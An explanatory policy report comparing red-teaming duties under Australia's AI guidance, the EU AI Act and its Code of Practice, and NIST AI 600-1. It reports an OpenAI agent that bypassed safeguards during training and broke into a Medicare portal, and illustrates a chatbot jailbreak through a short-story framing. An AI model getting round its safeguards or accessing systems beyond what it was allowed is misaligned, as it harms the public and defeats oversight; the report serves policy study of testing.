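# Red-teaming requirements in Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, and NIST AI 600-1

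## Red teaming and the texts that ask for it

Red teaming means testing something by acting as its adversary. A red team that tests an artificial intelligence (AI) product tries to make it fail, cause harm or ignore its safeguards, and records what worked so that the developer can fix the product. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and Australia have all included red teaming in official texts on AI. The texts use the same terms ("red teaming", "adversarial testing"), but not always for the same activity, and some of the texts are law while others are only advice.

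Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A tester asks it how to forge a payslip for a loan application, and it refuses. The tester asks again posing as a fraud investigator who needs a sample for staff training, then in Portuguese, then as the author of a short story about a forger. The chatbot answers the short-story request. The tester saves the exact wording, the answer and the version of the chatbot, which gives the developer a specific fault to fix.

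### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark test would put a fixed set of questions to the same chatbot and report a score. That makes products easy to compare, but the test would miss the short-story trick unless somebody had included it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that results on benchmark datasets may not carry over to real-world conditions, partly because small changes in a prompt can change the answer. The warning appears in NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

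Penetration testers would attack the bank's computers. They might look for a route through the chatbot into the customer database, and they would not much care what the chatbot says about payslips. In computer security, the line between penetration testing and red teaming is blurry. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for specialists, a red team models a particular adversary and maps the weak points as that adversary would see them, while penetration testers attack a given system to find holes in it. The US federal security control that ATO Pathways reproduces as *CA 8.2* treats red teaming as the wider exercise, which extends to the whole organisation and can include deceptive emails and phone calls to staff.

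An audit measures a system against existing written requirements, which is roughly how the glossary of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the current Australian text, defines it. An auditor could check whether the bank ran the tests it promised without ever prompting the system. Security researchers have long insisted on separating audits from red teaming, and Feffer and colleagues cite a practical reason to do so. People who think they are being audited may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

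### From the military to chatbots

The practice of appointing someone to argue the enemy's side is centuries old and has roots in warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for those who represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted both the method and the name.

AI companies borrowed red teaming in turn. Feffer and colleagues compare six early exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. Some organisers ran a single round, while others ran several and used early results to decide what to test next. Testers in one exercise looked for national security risks, while those in others looked for anything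 "harmful".

The move into AI also changed what counts as a finding. An intruder either reaches the database or does not, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Who gets to make that judgement is a central question of *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. An official definition partly settles this in advance by specifying which failures a red team should look for.

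### The official definitions

The first definition compared here comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NIST reworded this definition in 2024. Australia took its definition from a different source in 2025, and the EU has none. The table sorts the definitions by four kinds of failure that a tester might find.

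| Text | Discriminatory output | Misuse | Dangerous capabilities | Security holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Named | Named | Not named, though misuse covers much of this | Covered as "vulnerabilities" |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Named | Not named | Not named; "harmful" outputs come closest | Covered as "vulnerabilities" |
| Australia's guidance (2025) | Outside the wording | Inside only where security is at stake | Outside; the glossary has a separate term | The core of the definition |
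| EU AI Act (2024) and Code (2025) | No definition | No definition | No definition | No definition |

The order's definition of red teaming is broad. It mentions adversarial methods only in its second sentence, which describes what red teams do "most often". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, points out that a structured test could therefore qualify without any simulated attack, which is very different from what red teaming means in security work. Feffer and colleagues call the description strikingly vague. It leaves open which risks a red team can be expected to catch, who besides the developer should take part, and how to document and report the results.

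NIST describes red teaming twice, on consecutive pages of the profile's appendix. One description is close to the order's first sentence, but it adds inaccurate outputs to the examples and omits misuse and unforeseen behaviour. Since these are only examples, the omission excludes nothing, but the addition means that a chatbot quoting the wrong interest rate counts as a red-team finding. The other description covers a "model or system" and includes examining how bad behaviour could come about and stress-testing safeguards. NIST files the whole practice under "structured public feedback", next to focus groups and field tests with users, where a security engineer is unlikely to look for it.

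Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre defines red teaming, or adversarial testing, in its glossary as a simulated adversarial attempt, under realistic conditions, at a "comprehensive assessment of the security capability of the AI system and organisation". The Centre credits NIST's computer-security glossary, whose entry for *red team exercise* is almost word for word the same. The Australian version replaces "information system" with "AI system" and omits the phrase in which the adversary tries to "compromise organizational missions and/or business processes". Without that phrase, the definition no longer states the attacker's goal and, read literally, describes an adversary attempting an assessment.

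The choice of source affects what counts as red teaming. If the bank's chatbot gives worse loan advice to customers with foreign-sounding names, without anyone tricking it, that is plainly a red-team finding under the American wordings but not under the Australian one, because the bank's security is not in question. A test of whether bank staff notice and respond to an attack fits the Australian wording, which treats the organisation as part of the target, but fits the American ones badly.

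The National Artificial Intelligence Centre probably did not mean to exclude so much. It lists NIST's generative AI profile among the texts its guidance follows, discusses unwanted bias at length elsewhere, and covers dangerous capabilities in its glossary under "AI capability evaluation". NIST's glossary also has an AI-specific entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which repeats the first sentence of the executive order's definition and would have matched the profile. The Centre may simply have picked the older entry. Still, a company that looks up "red teaming" after reading it in the Australian guidance will find it defined as a security exercise.

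Neither red teaming nor adversarial testing is among the EU AI Act's 68 definitions, which the European Commission lists on its *Article 3* page. The closest thing to an explanation is the phrase "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)" in an annex on technical documentation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Annex XI*. Red teaming is therefore one example of adversarial testing.

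When EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they used the term "red-teaming" but again did not define it. It appears in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the operative articles) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under the recital, the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, among other activities, where national law supplies a defence. Without a definition, a tester who relies on the recital may not know whether their work qualifies.

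The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. It treats red teaming as one method of evaluation, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, according to the summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. But the glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has no entry for red teaming. It does define "model evaluation", in effect as a technique for assessing systemic risk at any stage.

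The Code sets the scope of testing through a list of risks. Testing must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Dangerous capabilities are therefore central to the European requirements, whereas the Australian definition omits them and the American ones cover them only indirectly. Discrimination appears only among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks.

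### Model and system, developer and deployer

The definitions also differ on whether the test covers a model or a system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the product built around the model, including its interface, filters, tools and data. In the bank's case, the model might come from a large AI company, while the system is the chatbot, including the bank's instructions and the link to customer accounts.

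A red team can get different results from a model and from the system built on it. A filter in the chatbot may catch the payslip request even if the bare model would answer it, and a link to customer accounts may let the chatbot leak data that the model alone could not reach. The executive order's definition mentions only systems, while NIST's fuller wording covers both. The Code concerns models, and its glossary says that "model" generally includes all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Testing only the public version would therefore leave out some of what the Code covers.

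Responsibility is divided along similar lines. A developer builds the model or system, and a deployer uses a system to provide a service or run its own work. EU law uses "provider" for a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre splits developers into those who build models and those who assemble systems, and notes that one organisation can hold several roles. It also says that heavy customisation can turn deployment into development. A bank that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, but if it retrains the model on its own data and connects it to its accounts, it may also be a developer.

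### A regulation, a code and voluntary guidance

**The EU AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds people and companies directly in every member state, without national legislation. Its duties for providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI take effect in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) began on 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which the Act regulates because of their use, such as hiring tools. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 or, for AI in certain regulated products, on 2 August 2028, according to the Official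 Journal of the European Union.

**The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** dates from 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and companies choose whether to sign. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the testing rules. That chapter applies only to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models.

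Companies have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must show compliance some other way. In the July 2026 amendment, lawmakers described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity, so regulators do not have to assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

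**Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard**, published on 5 September 2024, consists of ten voluntary guardrails for every organisation in the AI supply chain. In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre published its *Guidance for AI adoption*, which condenses the standard into six practices and extends its advice for developers. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) page now directs readers to that guidance. The page also assures businesses that if they comply with the standard they will comply with international laws. That assurance is too strong, because an Australian company that sells a hiring tool in the EU will have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, whatever guidance it has followed at home.

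**NIST AI 600-1**, published in July 2024, is a companion profile to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST released in January 2023. It suggests actions for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate generative AI, but does not require them. NIST wrote it as instructed by Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The policy database AGORA lists the order as defunct, under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The profile did not lapse with the order, because the parent framework is older and never depended on it. The order's definition of red-teaming no longer has any force of its own, but much of its wording survives in NIST's profile and glossary.

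## Australia: the voluntary testing guardrail and the plan for binding duties

Since 2024, Australia has given organisations voluntary advice on AI testing, including red teaming. The government also proposed binding rules in 2024, shelved them in 2025 and announced a narrower set in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. No bill had appeared by late November 2026, so the only testing instructions available to Australian companies are still voluntary.

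### From a list of harms to a decision to deploy

The fourth guardrail in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard covers testing, and its full text is in *The 10 guardrails* from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The standard is written mostly for deployers because, the Australian Government explains, they make up the majority of Australian businesses that use AI and had the greatest need for guidance. The government said the more complex advice for developers would follow in the next version. Although the standard is voluntary, it sometimes uses mandatory wording ("you must").

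Everything in guardrail 4 depends on the risk assessment that an organisation first carries out under guardrail 2. This assessment covers the risks of each AI system in its planned use and in unintended uses. The bank from the previous section might list four possible harms from its customer chatbot: it helps a fraudster, quotes a wrong interest rate, leaks account data, or gives some groups of customers worse advice than others.

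The bank then turns each harm into acceptance criteria (item 4.2.1), which are measurable conditions the chatbot must meet before customers can use it. Each criterion should be specific, objective, verifiable and directly linked to at least one of the harms. It also needs a threshold, such as "the chatbot gives the correct rate in at least 99% of 1,000 test questions" rather than "the chatbot gives accurate rates". The bank records each criterion in a registry, with its reasons for choosing it and for thinking it strict enough. In this example, the bank would have to explain why 99% is enough and 97% is not.

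The next step is the test plan (4.3.1), which has to cover every criterion and set out the methods, tools and metrics, as well as who on the testing team does what. The bank should test both the model and the whole system. Test data should resemble real use but should not come from the training data, since a model can do well on material it has already seen. The plan should also allow for questions with several acceptable answers, which are normal for a chatbot. For general-purpose systems, the plan should include adversarial testing.

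After the tests, the team writes a report (4.3.2) with the goals, the methods and metrics, and detailed results for each test case. For every failure, the team analyses the root cause, recommends a fix, and states whether the fix must come before deployment or can wait for a later release. For example, if a tester got the chatbot to describe a forged payslip by asking for a short story, the report would include that prompt and the answer. The root cause might be a filter that catches only direct requests.

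The person accountable for the system then decides whether to deploy it (4.3.3), and can deploy it only if it meets all the acceptance criteria. Under Guardrail 1, leaders cannot delegate or outsource this accountability, so the bank's executives could not pass it to the chatbot's supplier.

Once the chatbot is live, the bank monitors whether it still meets the criteria (4.4). The bank gives customers a way to report problems and keeps logs that an auditor could inspect. It also decides whether the risk is high enough to justify regular audits, and documents that decision (4.5). Auditors need independence, expertise and authority, and the team that developed the system should not lead the audit. The standard contains no similar condition for the people who test the system before deployment.

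These steps leave a fairly complete record. Under guardrail 9, the organisation includes the acceptance criteria and test results in an inventory of all its AI systems. Most of this record stays inside the organisation. Guardrail 8 says developers should give deployers the test results relevant to their use, as far as commercial secrecy allows, but no step involves sending anything to a regulator.

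### The warehouse example

The standard ends with four worked examples. In the last, a company wants an AI system that detects accidents in a warehouse, and its acceptance criteria include a recall above 0.9 and a false discovery rate below 0.3.

Recall is the share of real accidents that the system catches:

recall = accidents detected ÷ all accidents

The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that turn out to be wrong:

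false discovery rate = false alarms ÷ all alarms

Suppose the test footage contains 100 accidents. The system has to detect at least 91. If it detects exactly 91, it can raise up to 38 false alarms, because 38 out of 129 alarms is about 0.295. A 39th false alarm would bring the proportion to 39 out of 130, which is exactly 0.3, and the system would fail.

The company needs both numbers. A system that raised the alarm every few seconds would have excellent recall, but staff would soon stop responding to it. A system that reacted only to the most obvious falls would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss many injured people. The chosen thresholds also show that the company considers missed accidents worse than false alarms, since it tolerates nearly three false alarms in ten but fewer than one missed accident in ten.

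The company also assigns a team to design edge cases, which are unusual situations that ordinary footage may not contain. The team might film someone lying half hidden behind a pallet or kneeling to tie a shoelace. This is close to red teaming because people are deliberately looking for ways to make the system fail, although nobody in the warehouse is actually trying to evade detection.

Criteria that rely on averages can also hide failures on edge cases. Suppose 5 of the 100 test accidents involve a partly hidden worker, and the system misses all five but detects the other 95. It passes with a recall of 0.95, even though it is useless to anyone who falls behind a pallet. The company can fix this by adding a criterion for hidden workers, and under item 4.2.3 organisations should update their criteria when the identified harms change. But someone first has to notice that all five misses involved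 hidden workers, which is why the report calls for case-by-case results and root causes.

### A single bullet on red teaming

Red teaming appears in the last of four bullets under 4.3.1. For general-purpose AI systems, such as those that run on large language models, the test plan should "include adversarial testing procedures such as red teaming". There is no further instruction on how to do it.

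Whether the adversarial-testing bullet applies depends on the kind of technology, regardless of the stakes. A café that uses a language model to answer questions about its lunch menu should red-team it. A lender with a purpose-built credit-scoring model need not, although its decisions matter far more and some applicants have good reason to try to fool it. One argument for this distinction is that people can type anything into a general-purpose chatbot, so a prepared list of test questions covers only a small part of what it will meet, whereas a credit model accepts a few dozen fields. But an applicant who learns that a certain job title raises the score can still exploit this. The lender's risk assessment should consider unintended uses, which might lead the lender to test for such tricks even though the adversarial-testing bullet does not apply.

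The bullet also does not specify how many testers are needed, what skills they should have, or how much time and access they should get. A bank could follow it by hiring ten specialists for a month or by having a project manager type in hostile questions for an afternoon. The words "such as" loosen it further, because an organisation could run an automated list of known attack prompts and call that adversarial testing. A fixed minimum would have been hard to choose, since the standard is voluntary and covers everyone from sole traders to major banks. However, the department could have scaled the effort to the risk assessment, as it did for audits.

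Under guardrail 4, known harms determine the criteria, and the criteria determine the tests, but red teaming is most useful for finding harms that nobody listed. If the bank's testers discover that the chatbot can be talked into revealing how the bank detects fraud, and the bank had not considered that harm, no criterion covers it. The chatbot then meets all its criteria, so the rule that blocks deployment does not apply, and the report could list the fault as something to fix in a future release. A careful manager would add a criterion and delay the launch. Guardrail 4.2.3 gives the manager a basis for doing so, but 4.3.3 does not require it.

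Guardrail 4 also does not specify when to repeat red-teaming. Chatbots change after launch, sometimes because the supplier replaces the underlying model. Under guardrail 2 the bank should reassess its risks after a significant change, and under 4.4 it should keep checking the chatbot against its criteria. Neither step mentions new adversarial tests, so the bank would have to recognise for itself that last year's red-team report is out of date.

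### What the 2025 guidance changed for a chatbot's deployer

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's October 2025 guidance comes with a crosswalk that maps each item of the standard to the new guidance. Item 4.3.1, the test plan, maps to practice 5.1.2, which does not mention red teaming. Red teaming appears in practice 5.3.1 as one example of the evaluations that developers of general-purpose AI should carry out.

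For a bank that buys a finished chatbot, the change looks like this.

| Step | Standard (September 2024) | Guidance (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable, linked to a harm, and justified in a registry (4.2.1) | Clear criteria that suit the use and its risks (5.1.2) |
| Tests before deployment | Model and system tests that cover every criterion (4.3.1) | Testing before deployment with suitable methods (5.1.2) |
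| Red teaming | Part of the test plan for any general-purpose system (4.3.1) | Not named for deployers; an example for developers of general-purpose AI (5.3.1) |
| The supplier's tests | Request methods and results (9.2.5) | Request methods and results, and check them against the bank's own criteria (5.1.4) |
| Independent look at the tests | Only through an audit, if the risk warrants one (4.5.1) | Independent review of test methods and results, by insiders or outsiders (5.3.2) |

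The bank therefore lost an explicit instruction to red-team its chatbot. Under the standard, deployers already had to request their suppliers' test results, but a bank could file them unread. Clause 5.1.4 improves on this because the bank now has to consider whether those tests are relevant to its own criteria. The independent review in 5.3.2 is the larger addition, because someone other than the testers now examines how they tested. That person can work for the bank, however, and reviewing a test is different from attacking the chatbot again.

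Moving red teaming to developers is consistent with the government's 2024 promise to give them their own guidance in the next version of the standard. It also makes sense for some dangers. A bank, for example, lacks the staff and access to find out whether a language model could help someone build a weapon, and it would be wasteful for a thousand deployers to try.

For the bank's own product, the move is harder to defend, because the developer's red team never saw the filters and account links that the bank added. A conscientious bank can still infer a need for red teaming from 5.1.2, since its test methods should reflect its risks and deliberate misuse is an obvious risk for a public chatbot, but the 2024 text stated this explicitly.

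The Centre also publishes a shorter "foundations" version for organisations that are new to AI. Its advice is essentially to ask the supplier for evidence of testing, try the system before launch and monitor it afterwards. This is realistic for a small business, but it means the least experienced deployers will rely most on tests that someone else designed for another product.

### The binding guardrails that never arrived

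The government knew from the start that advice might not be enough. The Responsible AI Index for 2024, a survey of Australian businesses for the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, found that 78% agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had adopted the corresponding practices. The survey covered responsible AI in general, so the share that had done any red-teaming could be higher or lower. Still, it suggests that many companies will endorse a voluntary standard without following it.

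The Minister for Industry and Science (2024), then Ed Husic, launched the voluntary standard that September, while a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings was open for comment. The four-week consultation ended on 4 October 2024. Under the proposals, a system could count as high-risk because of its known or foreseeable uses, and a general-purpose model could count as high-risk because not all of its uses can be foreseen. The law would then have required developers of such models to test them, whatever products the models were used in.

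The voluntary guardrails were meant to match the mandatory ones. The Australian Government explained at the time that the first nine, including testing, closely followed their mandatory counterparts. Only the tenth differed, with the voluntary set calling for stakeholder engagement instead of conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a product meets the legal requirements. Companies could therefore use the voluntary standard to prepare for the mandatory guardrails. The department encouraged this, telling them that their records would be the foundation for showing compliance with future regulation.

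On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan and stopped work on the mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the pause gave business what it wanted. The plan relies on existing laws and the regulators who already enforce them. It also created an AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute's job is to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities and share what it learns.

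Australia had thus dropped a proposed duty for companies to test and instead set up a public body that tests some models itself. The institute can probably examine a leading model more skilfully than most deployers could, but it will not examine the bank's chatbot. Companies that had kept careful test records for a future assessment had also lost the main reason the government gave them for doing so.

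Legislation returned to the agenda in July 2026. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, and on 15 July the government set up an office to design them and put them into law. The early details had little to do with testing models. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres, and strong copyright protections. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that data centres would also have to underwrite new power supplies. Testing remained a task for the institute. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, reported that month that the institute had begun to test the most advanced systems.

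### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 changed the government's plan. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by using websites) gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, which holds statistics about Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files. The government was still unaware of the incident in July, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and OpenAI apologised, according to Wang (2026), in *澳大利亚将对人工智能开发企业提出强制性安全要求*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

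CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) describes the agent as a model that bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked the website. The model was not on sale. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. The government first ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. It also commissioned a rapid review from several agencies, including the AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cyber security.

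The direct damage seems to have been small. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* agreed that the incident mattered mainly for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The review found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both its timing and the way it was made. It also criticised the government. The government's procedures work well for malicious hackers, but the agencies were unsure whether this incident was something new, so nobody considered the wider policy questions early on.

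The reviewers also expect more such incidents, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia. They think advanced AI systems will continue to behave in ways that are hard to predict, monitor and control, and that even the companies that build them do not know the full extent of the risks. If they are right, this directly affects guardrail 4, because its acceptance criteria cover only harms that somebody has thought of. Before June 2026, few lists of potential harms probably included a model breaking into a foreign health portal during its training.

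The review has 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. It published only the recommendations that day and has since released the full report. The first two are about closer contact with the leading AI companies, through staff exchanges, technical cooperation and encouragement to do research and safety work in Australia. The third is that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Others concern criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the reviewers suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

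Several of these recommendations use the word "consider", so accepting them commits the government only to looking at the options. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date for reporting.

### The six duties announced in November 2026

On the same day, Albanese announced six safety and security duties for "frontier AI companies" and a regulator to enforce them. The government defines these companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This definition will need a threshold or a list before anyone can apply it, because the most advanced models change from year to year.

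Nearly every account includes three of the announced requirements. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and ongoing disclosure of safety and security frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage serious risks.

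Independent evaluation is the closest of these to red teaming, but the term is broader. It could mean running a benchmark, reading the company's own test reports or spending weeks attacking the model. Officials told reporters that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The government has not yet explained how much access evaluators would get, whether they could test versions without safeguards, or what would happen if a model did badly. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said in Information Age that the government should set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models, since a law needs competent people to carry it out.

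All of this is announced policy, not yet law. Some headlines suggest otherwise, including *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), but that article puts the legislation in early 2027 and notes that the civil penalties are still unspecified. *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the regulator as "planned" on 20 November. Governments often change such plans before legislating, and this government has already dropped one set of AI guardrails.

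Even if Parliament passes the six duties as announced, they will not restore the mandatory guardrails that the government dropped in 2025. Those guardrails would have applied to hospitals, employers and lenders that used AI in high-risk ways, and to the developers of that AI. The new duties would apply to only a handful of companies, most of them foreign. They would not cover the bank and its chatbot, and the 2025 guidance will still be voluntary for deployers like the bank. The bank may benefit indirectly, since independent evaluators might find faults in the model it buys, but their evaluations would not cover the filters and account links that the bank added.

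### Would a test before deployment have helped?

The November plan is a response to the Medicare incident, which the testing Australia recommends in Guardrail 4 could not have prevented, even if OpenAI had followed it fully. The guardrail calls for tests before an organisation deploys a system. Deployment includes internal use, such as letting a new model write the company's software, but it does not include training. The agent entered the portal while the model was still in training, before the first tests would have taken place.

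The same could happen under the new duties, depending on how Parliament words them. If evaluators receive a model shortly before its release, they will be too late to address anything it did in training. With rapid notification, Australia would have learned of the breach in June instead of September. That would have helped the people who have to secure the website a good deal, but it would not have kept the agent out. The duty on security controls fits the case best because it covers every stage of development. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training, so some controls existed and failed.

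Red teaming could help show whether such controls work if the red team attacks the training environment as well as the model. Before a training run starts, testers could take the role of an agent and try to reach the open internet. This ordinary security work fits Australia's security-focused definition of red teaming unusually well. Testers could also examine the model at intervals during training, with the network disconnected, to check whether it has started to probe its surroundings.

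Neither method is completely reliable. Human testers may miss a route that a model finds after thousands of attempts, and training changes a model continuously, so one version's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the model will behave a few days later. Frequent tests also slow down a very expensive process, and competing companies will resist them. But the alternative in the current Australian texts is to wait until the model is finished before testing it.

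The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could settle some of this indirectly. An accused company would need to show that it took reasonable steps, and a court would have to decide whether those steps include attacking the company's own training environment before switching it on. A bill that named the stages at which evaluators may test a model would answer the question sooner, before another incident involving a government website.

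## The EU AI Act's adversarial testing duty for the most capable models

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing of the model. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, while Australia is still drafting a binding duty of this kind.

### Which models come under the duty

The duty can apply only to general-purpose models. It is hard to check whether a model can do a wide enough range of tasks to qualify, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a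 model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

The class of models with systemic risk is much smaller. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is 100 times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

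The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

### Working out the compute

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

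Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. With 15.6 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) uses 15 trillion tokens for the same model and also gives about 4 × 10^25. The table compares the model with three smaller ones, the last two of which are anonymous examples from the Commission's guidelines.

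| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Probably general-purpose, but below the presumption |
| 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose, but below the presumption |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below both lines |

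The 70-billion-parameter model is not far below the threshold and would have crossed it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. The total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating the developer's own training data. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This model could use another 3.7 × 10^24 operations for these purposes before the presumption applies.

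Compute spent on red teaming does not count towards a model's total, which is sensible because a company near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. The exclusion for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is more questionable. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, although the smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability.

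Companies can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would reach 10^25 operations in about 18 days. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30% either way. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

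### Notification, rebuttal and designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run starts. The notification can therefore arrive before there is a model to test.

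The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well below the level of the most advanced models. This argument gets easier to make over time for a model of a given size, because the European Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard. A company cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

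Lawyers disagree about how much the company should have to prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Under the Commission's guidelines, high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the class, and the company then has to show that the risk is absent. The difference matters most for a very capable model with few users, whose developer might say that it cannot cause large-scale harm.

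The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, start with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

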